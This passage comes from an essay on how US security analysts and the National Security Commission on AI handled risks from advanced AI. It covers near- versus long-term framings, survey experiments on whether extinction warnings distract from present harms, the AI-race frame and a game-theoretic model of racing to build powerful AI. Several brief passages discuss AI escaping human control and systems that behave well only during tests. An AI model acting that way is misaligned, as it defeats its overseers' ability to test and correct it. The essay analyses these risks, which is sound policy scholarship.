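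The cost in money was small. Musk's gift of $10 million was less than one per cent of a year's federal spending on unclassified AI research. The same sum would have gone a long way in nuclear arms control, as Geist could point out, but nothing suggests that Musk would have spent it there. In at least one case, concern about advanced AI probably increased funding for nearer problems. Open Philanthropy gave priority to risks from advanced AI, but the analysts it funded at CSET mostly studied subjects such as competition with China.

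The loss of credibility is harder to measure. An official who has just heard an analyst predict the end of humanity may take her less seriously when she warns that a program misreads radar. This fear is reasonable, but ridicule causes much of the loss, and an analyst who jokes about the Terminator makes the subject more embarrassing for the next person who raises it.

Later research bears on this only indirectly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, whereas concern rose when people heard about lost jobs or mental health. Even if extinction warnings waste effort, they do not necessarily make audiences distrust what the speaker says next.

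### Near-term and long-term

Baum answered Crawford in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2016. He argued that some measures would help with both near-term and long-term dangers, so people did not have to choose between them. He wanted AI researchers to value benefit to society above technical achievement, governments to develop more expertise, and engineers to learn how to prevent harmful side effects. Such engineering could help keep a drone built to kill terrorists from killing civilians, and a superintelligence built to trade shares from attacking people.

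Baum was right about such research, but his argument, like the White House's claim that policies would be the same either way, holds only for work that helps with both superintelligence and nearer dangers. A law on police use of face recognition would do nothing about superintelligence, and research on machines that behave well only during tests would do little about surveillance. People still have to decide how much of each kind of work to do.

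Others tried to reconcile the two groups of researchers. In 2018 Baum described a split between "presentists", who wanted to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted to focus on AI that might transform the world. In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed their own way to bridge the "two seemingly separate communities".

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels themselves caused some of the trouble. Prunkl worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Whittlestone at a Cambridge centre for the study of AI. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things:

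- **Capabilities:** whether the problem comes from existing AI or from much more advanced systems.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects are immediate or far in the future.
- **Certainty:** how well people understand the problem.
- **Extremity:** how large the harm could be.

Each is a matter of degree, and the four need not go together. A rough classification of some dangers that security analysts discussed shows this:

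| Danger | AI required | When the effects come | How well understood | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that misidentifies targets | Existing | At once | Fairly well | Many deaths |
| Mass surveillance | Existing | Now, perhaps for generations | Partly | Lasting loss of freedom |
| Drones that find missile submarines | Existing or slightly better | Within years | Partly | Nuclear war |
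| Superintelligence | Far more advanced | Unknown, perhaps decades | Poorly | Extinction |

The submarine-hunting drones Geist describes need only modest technology, but their worst case is closer in severity to Bostrom's than to a misidentified truck. An analyst might prefer to work on the drones because the technology is nearer, because people understand it better or because they can do more about it. Any of these may be a good reason, but if she only calls the drones "near-term", her readers can't tell which one she means.

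Prunkl and Whittlestone show how dividing AI concerns into near-term and long-term leads people to misread each other. In 2016 Etzioni cited a survey as evidence that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument did not require it to come soon. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether work on the danger was important and likely to succeed. Prunkl and Whittlestone also worry that the division neglects issues in between, such as the effects of AI on society five or ten years ahead.

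*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) went further and argued that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Geist had made a similar point about nuclear weapons in 2015. If this is right, some work on nearer dangers also lowers the risk of extinction, though it would not help anyone control a superintelligence.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

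Nobody tested the distraction argument experimentally in this period. Hoes and Gilardi later did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans that June.

One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading about catastrophic risk, in points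 on the rating scale. The p-values account for the many hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
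| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which was not quite statistically significant and did not recur in the third. The studies differed slightly, since participants in the second rated one randomly chosen statement of each type and those in the third rated them all.

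*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" draw attention away from present ones.

Her caution is justified, especially for officials and think tanks. Someone filling in a survey can give every danger a high rating, but a congressional committee that holds a hearing on superintelligence has one fewer day for hacking, even if its members worry about hacking as much as before. Think tanks also depend on sponsors, and officials on lobbyists, while survey participants face neither pressure. The participants rated the risks soon after reading a few headlines, in 2024, when ChatGPT had made AI familiar, so their answers are weak evidence about a Pentagon office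 in 2017 that had heard the same warnings for years. A better test would compare hearings, budgets and publications before and after superintelligence became a popular subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, still lists the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

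## AI as a race between states

Security analysts' papers on AI focused on competition with China and, to a lesser extent, Russia. Many used the race frame, describing AI mainly as a contest between states in which the danger is coming second. Analysts who think about AI this way don't have to reject the claim that it could cause human extinction, because the claim never comes up.

### Putin's open lesson

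On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin spoke to Russian students from Yaroslavl in a televised "open lesson". According to GantNews, he said that AI was the future of all mankind and brought huge opportunities, but also threats that were hard to foresee. He then made the famous remark that whoever becomes the leader in AI will become the ruler of the world. He also said that it would be better if no single "pair of hands" had a monopoly, and that if Russia led the field it would share its technology with the world, as it did with nuclear technology. AP's *Putin* (2017) gave a stronger translation, in which he called a monopoly "strongly undesirable".

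Putin's offer to share may not have been sincere, since Russia had little prospect of leading the field and countries that expect to fall behind have good reason to favor sharing. Still, his remarks as a whole are at least as much a warning about concentrated power as a declaration of intent. Fortune (2017) noted that some outlets had misreported them as a plan for Russia to take over the world with AI.

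The remark got so much attention partly because the Chinese government had published a national plan that July to lead the world in AI by 2030. A few days after Putin's lesson, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the "most likely cause of WW3". Security analysts could use this more easily than his 2014 warning that AI itself was an existential threat, since preventing wars was already their job. Kania quoted the tweet in the same article in which she called superintelligence a relatively distant possibility.

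Putin's sentence became a standard way to begin a paper. Horowitz (2018) opened *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* with it and kept the words about unpredictable threats. The CNAS primer of June 2018 quoted only the part about ruling the world, directly after China's goal for 2030 in a passage about a "technology race", as evidence that Russia was interested in AI. That is a fair use, but a policymaker who had read only the primer would not know that Putin had spoken of threats, monopoly or sharing.

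The phrase "AI arms race" spread at about the same time. In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 review essay in Foreign Affairs, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reported fewer than 300 Google results for the phrase before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. Such counts are crude, and people were writing more about every aspect of AI, but the idea clearly reached politics. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, began with the presidential candidate Andrew Yang, who had told a Democratic debate that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race" to China. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise it, also framed AI as a race.

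### Whether it was an arms race

Paul Scharre tested the phrase against a definition. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, took the definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who had set out several conditions in 1979:

- Two or more countries increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time.
- They do so because of the rivalry and not for domestic reasons.
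- Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- They have roughly comparable capabilities.

Wallace considered growth in military spending of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, to be normal. In an arms race, spending growth exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. The classic examples are the naval contest between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

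Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about capabilities and interdependence, but he found that spending on AI fell far short. Bloomberg Government, a research service, estimated that the Pentagon would put $5 billion into AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Wallace's test concerns growth in spending rather than AI's share of the budget, but the estimate still supports Scharre. Doubling AI spending in a year would have raised the whole budget by only 0.7 per cent. For AI alone to raise it by 10 per cent, the Pentagon would have had to spend about $75 billion on AI, fifteen times as much.

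The estimate covers only one country and leaves out private companies, which did most of the spending on AI. Scharre replied that most of the private money was not going into weapons, so counting it would make the term "arms race" even less suitable. Years later he told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI accounted for roughly 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, and described the contest as an "adoption competition" over which armed forces could put the technology to use.

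The other objection to the phrase "arms race" concerned AI itself. Scharre quoted Heather Roff, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that the arms race frame "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". He added that AI is not a weapon like a missile or a tank, but resembles electricity or the internal combustion engine. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made the same comparison. So did CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), but it predicted many arms races, as states and violent groups developed new algorithms whose civilian and military uses would be hard to tell apart.

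Roff and Scharre made the stronger case about the word "race". But we can learn little about whether laboratories and armies are hurrying by checking whether military budgets are growing by 10 per cent, and Scharre did not claim otherwise. He thought AI had created a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind.

### Why the extinction claim did not fit

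People who describe AI as an arms race, a technology race or strategic competition between states usually make three assumptions, each of which makes it hard to consider a machine that nobody can control.

One assumption in treating AI as a race between states is that the danger comes from a rival state. An official who worries about China wants to know what Chinese laboratories can do and how to stay ahead of them. The danger in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a machine that humans cannot control, and it would be just as great if the machine were built in California.

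Describing AI as a race between states assumes that AI will obey whoever gets it first. Putin's claim that the leader in AI will rule the world depends on the AI doing what the leader wants. In Bostrom's scenario, the winner of the race would lose control to the AI. Writers who describe AI as a source of national power assume this won't happen, usually without noticing. Comparing AI to electricity corrects the idea that it is a weapon but still treats it as only a tool, since electricity has no goals of its own.

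The last assumption is that caution means delay, and delay means losing. Robert Work asked in 2016 what the United States should do if its competitors went "to Terminators" that made decisions faster than people did, "even if they're bad". The question was serious, and Work plainly did not like the prospect, but he framed the other side's speed as the problem to solve, so any proposal to slow down needed a special defence. Will Roper, the Air Force's chief buyer of weapons, went further in a 2020 article, writing that "The only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it". People who took the extinction claim seriously wanted more testing, and some wanted to go more slowly, which would have sounded like advice to lose to a reader who agreed with Roper.

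Critics of the race frame did not necessarily take superintelligence more seriously. In Foreign Affairs (2019), Scharre argued that the real danger was that the perception of a race would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe AI, rather than that a country would fall behind. He added that the risks were not "something out of science fiction", that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising", and that the real threat would come from humans. He treated human recklessness and an uncontrollable machine as alternatives, although one would expect a reckless rush to make such a machine more likely.

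### A race to build the first powerful AI

By 2014, analysts could already draw on a paper that considered an AI race and a loss of control together. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to develop the first very powerful AI. Armstrong and his colleagues assume, rather than argue, that there is some chance of a disaster, and that the chance rises the more the winning team skimps on precautions.

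Four quantities matter:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number anywhere between 0 and μ.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability *c* minus its level of precautions *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so a team with *e* = 0 does not care who succeeds, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability matters more when its upper limit, μ, is higher. If μ is 10, the most capable team nearly always wins, whatever precautions it takes. If μ is 0.5, skimping on precautions matters more than capability.

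Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest version of the model, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They thought this was close to the real state of AI research, because laboratories knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, more to the team than a rival's win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/*n*. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses total safety.

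If μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, a race between two teams has an *s* of 1 (2/2) and no risk of disaster. With five teams, *s* falls to 2/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent.

The model has two other versions. In one, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In the other, everybody's capability is public. This table, worked out from the formulas in the paper, gives the chance of disaster in all three versions when μ is 2:

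| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because each has less to lose. Cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. It also makes the team more likely to ruin its own victory, but that matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. More teams make the race safer, however, when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because weak teams then take the risks and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race. If μ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from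 about 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

Greater enmity makes a team accept more risk to avoid losing, and halving enmity among five teams with no information reduces the danger from 60 per cent to 20.

Surprisingly, more information can make the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak gains a reason to gamble, and when everything is public, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, enmity is 1, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.2. It would then have a nearly 20 per cent chance of success, which it prefers to a rival's success. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, so that the second team could not get ahead even with no precautions. The leader then wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

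These percentages are not forecasts, because the values of μ and *e* in the example are invented and the real ones are unknown. The model also assumes that there is a single prize, won at a single moment, and that precautions only slow a team down. In practice, some safety work makes a product better, and armed forces want weapons they can trust. The model is too optimistic in assuming that teams know exactly how much danger they are creating and care about it. A government that assumed the machine would obey its makers would take fewer precautions.

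Still, the model shares the assumptions of the race frame, in which rivals compete for an enormous prize and fear coming second. A chance of disaster is consistent with all of them. An analyst could reasonably have doubted that the chance was large enough to matter, but the race was no reason to doubt it. If anything, the race makes disaster more likely, and an analyst who believed that AI would decide who ruled the world already believed it would be very powerful.

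Some political scientists made this connection at the time. In a 2017 talk in Boston, Dafoe, then at Yale and Bostrom's institute, raised the conjecture that getting an advanced AI to share human values might not be very hard if its developers had enough time to test the final system, but would be almost impossible if they did not. If so, he said, much depends on whether they have the time and incentive to run the tests, and he thought this made it essential to study how to prevent a race. He also reported a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent probability that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

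### Critics within foreign policy

Most foreign-policy writers who objected to describing AI as a race were worried about disasters smaller than human extinction. Zwetsloot and colleagues reviewed *AI Superpowers*, in which the investor Kai-Fu Lee argued that China would soon match or overtake the United States. Lee thought that the difficult research was mostly done and that success now depended on data, which China had in abundance. The reviewers replied that deep learning had advanced through many small innovations, which were continuing, and that data is useful mainly for the problems it relates to; data on which news stories Chinese readers click, for example, does not help track a submarine.

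They also found that China's ambitious plans tended to fall short in practice. Other analysts had cited a $150 billion Chinese semiconductor fund, but it had invested $12 billion since 2014, while South Korea's Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its semiconductor business in 2017 alone. They wrote that exaggerating China's strength made a zero-sum conversation worse and could lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early or spread dangerous technology by mistake.

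The racing model suggests that exaggerating a rival's progress could increase the risk of disaster as well as distort debate, although Armstrong and his colleagues did not include mistaken beliefs in it. When capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. At an enmity of 1, a team that is ahead by 1 can choose total safety. If a bestseller leads that team to believe it is ahead by only 0.1, it will choose a safety level of 0.1 and run an unnecessary 90 per cent risk of disaster.

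In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that either talk of a race or an actual race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. They looked for other ways to describe the development of powerful AI that would encourage cooperation. In a report for Brookings, Ryan Hass and Zach Balin saw the same problem between Washington and Beijing, whose public statements and national plans were reinforcing a zero-sum dynamic.

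Scharre gave the most detailed account of how haste causes accidents. His main example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which then caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The pressure came from the budget, so this is not really evidence about international races. But if a funding deadline was enough to make the Pentagon skip two-thirds of the tests, fear of China could probably do the same.

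Scharre also worried about speed on the battlefield. If one side lets machines make decisions faster than people can, the other side may have to follow, until commanders can no longer limit or end a war. He compared this to high-speed trading, which has contributed to sudden market crashes. Regulators can halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator can halt a war. This is a loss of human control, and Scharre used almost those words. The machines in his account are only doing their jobs too fast, however, and they have no reason to stop anyone from switching them off. (Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, also argued in 2018 that powerful technologies could escape control without being superintelligent.)

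Many people who feared superintelligence would have welcomed his remedies. He wanted rigorous testing, investment in safety research that other countries could see, agreements between rivals, and an end to official talk of an "AI arms race". Under the racing model, a country could help both sides by telling a rival how carefully it tests its systems, but revealing how capable they are might lead whoever is behind to take greater risks.

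### The case that the competition was real

Analysts may have been right to pay attention to China. Kania's *Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2017) described how the Chinese armed forces were pursuing many of the same technologies as the Pentagon, with AI chief among them. In The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison warned that China was progressing rapidly and could overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade. He also saw danger in the contest itself, and listed unanswered questions about the dangers of an unconstrained AI arms race.

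In an essay summarised by HSToday, Justin Sherman argued that the phrase "arms race" wrongly treated many different technologies as one, but he considered the competition real and expected AI to strengthen states' economies and armed forces. Scharre used the industrial revolution to explain why the competition mattered. In 1790, Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output, and China had about a third. By 1900, Europe had 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2 per cent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. If AI is comparable to the steam engine, a country that falls behind could suffer greatly for a very long time.

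One argument for racing accepts the extinction claim. As TIME described it, some people fear that if a careful laboratory pauses, a more reckless one will build the machine instead. The racing model partly supports this argument, because a leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution. An American official could conclude that the safest policy is to get far ahead and then slow down. But this works only if the leader does slow down and its rivals do not respond to the growing gap by taking more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later paper, models when they would. In its model, a state that is behind cuts corners on safety if it is close to the leader and the two are highly hostile, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up. If the states are less hostile or the trailing state is much weaker, it avoids cutting corners until it has caught up. A bigger lead therefore reduces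 the risk in some rivalries and increases it in others.

Security institutions later took up these questions directly. Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, produced *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) with RAND. In it, Sarah Kreps argues that the dangers come largely from the long period of uncertainty before general AI arrives, so speeding up might make relations between states more stable. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that a state might race for superintelligence because it expects a decisive military advantage and assumes that its rivals put their own survival first. But if a superintelligence would be that powerful, losing control of it would also be a grave danger, and rivals who cared about survival might go to war to stop whoever was about to win.

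## The National Security Commission on AI and the risks of general AI

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president until 2021. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had said that people would unplug the Terminator if it showed up. Its vice chairman, Robert Work, had wanted people to weigh their fear of killer machines against the benefits of AI. The commissioners worked with ideas already common among analysts, such as the race with China, the gap between narrow and general AI, and the estimate that general AI was decades away.

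The commission mentioned the risks of general AI, but in short passages that are easy to miss among the hundreds of pages it wrote. Critics often claim that it never mentioned them.

### Mandate, members and method

Section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 required the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to consider how to "advance the development" of AI for the country's security and defence. That wording presupposes that faster development is good. The *Preface* to the commission's final report summarises the topics Congress added, including competitiveness, technological advantage, research, the workforce, data standards, ethics, the potential risks of military use and the future evolution of AI. On the last topic, Congress asked for "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology".

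Congress's definition of AI was also broad, and Bostrom's machine would easily meet it. According to a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, an introductory chapter of the commission's final report, the definition covered any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human", as well as software agents that achieve goals by planning, reasoning and making decisions.

Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the fifteen commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). The commission included Oracle chief executive Safra Catz, Andy Jassy of Amazon, and the computer scientist Andrew Moore, whose testing advice the White House had cited in 2016. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were also members, and both knew the debate about long-term AI risk well.

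The commission started work in the spring of 2019. It published an initial report that July and interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and Congress put some of its recommendations into law before the final report appeared. The commissioners held five public sessions, totaling about 15 hours, and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. On 1 March 2021 they approved the final report unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

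### An uncomfortable message

In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told the government that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be ready for AI by 2025. They asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion to bring advanced chip-making back to the country, and they expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. They thought the United States should embrace competition because it speeds up innovation, and that it had to win the contest with China.

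FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* reduced the report's more than 700 pages to a call for the Defense Department to deploy AI quickly. Inside Defense noted that the commissioners framed most of their findings in terms of competition with China. Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* (2019) had already described China as "on every tongue" at the commission's conference that November.

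The commission's *Draft Final Report*, released for comment in January 2021, borrowed the motto of the basketball coach John Wooden, "be quick, but don't hurry". It called for careful testing and warned that hurrying would be dangerous if it made Americans lose confidence in AI. But it also argued that delay would push all the risk onto the next generation, who might have to fight a modern enemy with outdated tools. That argument holds if the only danger is being without AI, but if some of the danger comes from the AI itself, delay can reduce the risk by giving researchers more time to make it safe.

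The commission's *Executive Summary* said that no historical comparison, not even electricity, captured AI's impact on national security. Expecting AI to be that powerful gave the commissioners reason to think about the risk of losing control of it. Yet in *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari described the concerns people had brought to the commission as worries that AI, "like any technology", could create new problems and worsen old ones. He wrote that the commission took these concerns seriously. People who accept the extinction claim, however, think AI differs from other technologies in its dangers as well as its benefits, because it may come to pursue goals of its own.

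### What the commissioners wrote about general AI

The terms "general AI", "superintelligence", "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in the final report's two opening letters, its preface, or its chapter on autonomous weapons. The discussion of general AI is in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". It begins with the familiar point that existing AI has shown narrow and deep abilities that differ fundamentally from human ones.

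The commissioners developed this idea in their January draft, noting that people learn without anyone labelling examples for them, carry skills from one task to another, and reason with a large stock of common sense. Some researchers expected general AI to need specific breakthroughs, while others expected the field to keep broadening AI's skills. The commissioners did not choose between these views but thought either route required significant progress. They wrote that if researchers succeeded, the impact would be enormous "economically, socially, and in terms of security".

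The commissioners then wrote that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but that the United States "should not shy away" from working towards systems with more human-like capabilities. The paragraph therefore recommended trying to build general AI, but did not discuss what might go wrong. JASON had made a similar recommendation in 2017, but had also discussed the existential warnings.

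The commissioners also gave little support for their estimate of "decades". Two pages earlier, they had written that forecasting AI is difficult, and that five years before, few people would have predicted programs that write text almost indistinguishable from a person's. They cited the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but gave no source for the claim that general AI was decades away. The only footnote in the paragraph making that claim is about efforts to build general AI, and it cites two lists of leading companies on technology websites. The lack of a source is strange, because the commissioners could have asked two of their own members, who had ties to laboratories trying to build general AI. Google, which Schmidt used to run, owned DeepMind, and Horvitz's employer, Microsoft, had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

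In the final report, the commissioners wrote that progress towards more general AI abilities could come in leaps and bring new risks. They advised the United States to monitor that progress and make sure that AI systems stay aligned with its goals and values. They did not explain what the risks were or mention extinction. They also gave officials no milestones to watch for, though the White House had published a list of them in 2016.

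In a footnote in the same chapter, the commissioners acknowledged that machine learning models are often so complex that people find them opaque and hard to interpret. A few lines later, they quoted an article by Moore to say that the question "is no longer how this technology works" but what it can do. That is sensible advice for a manager choosing software, but how the technology works is still the main question for anyone who wants to know whether people can control a much more capable system.

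### A request from outside

On 30 September 2020, three organisations responded to the commission's call for public comments by directly asking it to consider general AI. They were the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter of 2015; Seth Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute; and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which Stuart Russell had founded at Berkeley. In *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), they wrote that the possible arrival of general AI "in coming years or decades" deserved particular attention because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty".

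They put this in one sentence, at the end of a recommendation about geopolitical forecasts. They wanted intelligence agencies to pay more attention to new technologies, and complained that the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2035* had treated AI more as a jobs issue than a security issue. Their source on general AI was a magazine article by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, rather than anything by Bostrom or Russell. They cited the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but only to support the claim that deploying AI too early could make it less safe. Pandemics, climate change and autonomous weapons each got much more space.

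The three organisations probably wrote what they thought commissioners would read. This was a reasonable tactic, but it meant that even people who took the extinction claim seriously presented general AI to the commission as one topic for forecasters. That makes it less surprising that the commissioners gave general AI only a short passage.

Some of the three organisations' other advice would have helped with general AI without mentioning it. They warned that competition between great powers "cannot be the sole focus" of national security thinking about AI. They listed a mismatch between a system's objectives and human goals among the possible causes of failure in power grids and nuclear command systems. The commission's first interim report had called faster fielding of safe and reliable AI an ethical imperative, but the organisations feared that political and military incentives would favour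 speed over safety. They asked the Pentagon to reward people who find flaws in its systems.

### The dangers that got a chapter

Chapter 4, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, dealt with a more concrete loss of human control. The commissioners judged that armed forces could use autonomous weapons lawfully if the weapons were well designed and tested and a human commander authorised their use. They thought the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure this, and saw little evidence that Russia or China had equally rigorous ones. They opposed a global ban because states had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons, and a ban would mainly bind countries that obey international law.

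They were more worried about wars that nobody intended. A system might malfunction, two opposing systems might interact in ways nobody had tested, or people and machines might misread each other's signals. AI would also speed up fighting and leave less time to calm a crisis. The table lists the risks they named, the remedies they proposed, and how much each remedy would help with a general AI that people could not control.

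| Risk in chapter 4 | The commission's remedy | Value against an uncontrollable general AI |
|---|---|---|
| A state lets AI launch nuclear weapons | A public pledge that only people may authorise nuclear use, and pressure on Russia and China to match it | Some, since it denies machines one dangerous power |
| AI escalates a conflict by accident | Talks with Russia and China about crisis stability | Some, since rivals could use the same channel to discuss other dangers |
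| Weapons behave unpredictably | Shared standards with allies for developing and testing them | Little, if a system behaves well only during tests |
| Nobody can verify an arms control agreement | Research on technical means of verification | Considerable, since limits on advanced AI would need them too |
| Weapons spread to terrorists and rogue states | Research on features that stop unauthorised use | Little, since the danger does not depend on theft |

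The most concrete recommendation concerned nuclear weapons. The commissioners wanted the next review of American nuclear policy to state that only humans could decide to use them. They admitted that nobody could verify such a promise, but argued that it could still help, because a state has less reason to automate its own launch decisions if it believes its rivals have not done so. They noted reports that Russia had installed a system for automating launch authority, and that Chinese representatives in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that China would make a similar commitment. They still wanted AI to help with early warning, for example by checking one sensor against others to identify false alarms.

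In chapter 4, "loss of control" refers to unauthorised people using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon, not to AI escaping human control. The commissioners' model for preventing this was the electronic lock on nuclear weapons, a technology the United States shared with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. They doubted that AI had an equivalent that could be shared, because a safety feature that prevents accidental escalation might also make the weapon fight much better, and countries would not want to give a rival that advantage. Research on controlling general AI would raise the same problem if methods that make a machine more obedient also make it more useful.

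Chapter 7 of *The Final Report* is about "justified confidence", meaning good reasons to rely on a system. The table of contents lists the chapter's subjects as robust and reliable AI, cooperation between people and machines, testing and evaluation, leadership, and accountability and governance. These were mainly ways to make a system do its assigned job properly, though anyone who feared superintelligence would also want the government to be good at all of them.

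Just after the final report came out, Paul Scharre correctly noted at a CNAS event that the commission had devoted an entire chapter to the risks of AI-enabled weapons (CNAS 2021, transcript). The commissioners recognized that AI could cause harm, and they discussed at length the accidents they considered plausible.

### What the critics wanted

Most criticism in 2021 was about weapons and China. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reported both chapter 4's warning about escalation and the commission's rejection of a binding ban, and fully endorsed neither. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* discussed the same warning and listed the causes of escalation. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* objected that the report strengthened a belief already common among senior officials of both parties.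 According to Hendrix, in *AI and National Security*, Lucy Suchman, who studies how people and computers work together in war, wrote about six premises that she thought the commission had left unexamined.

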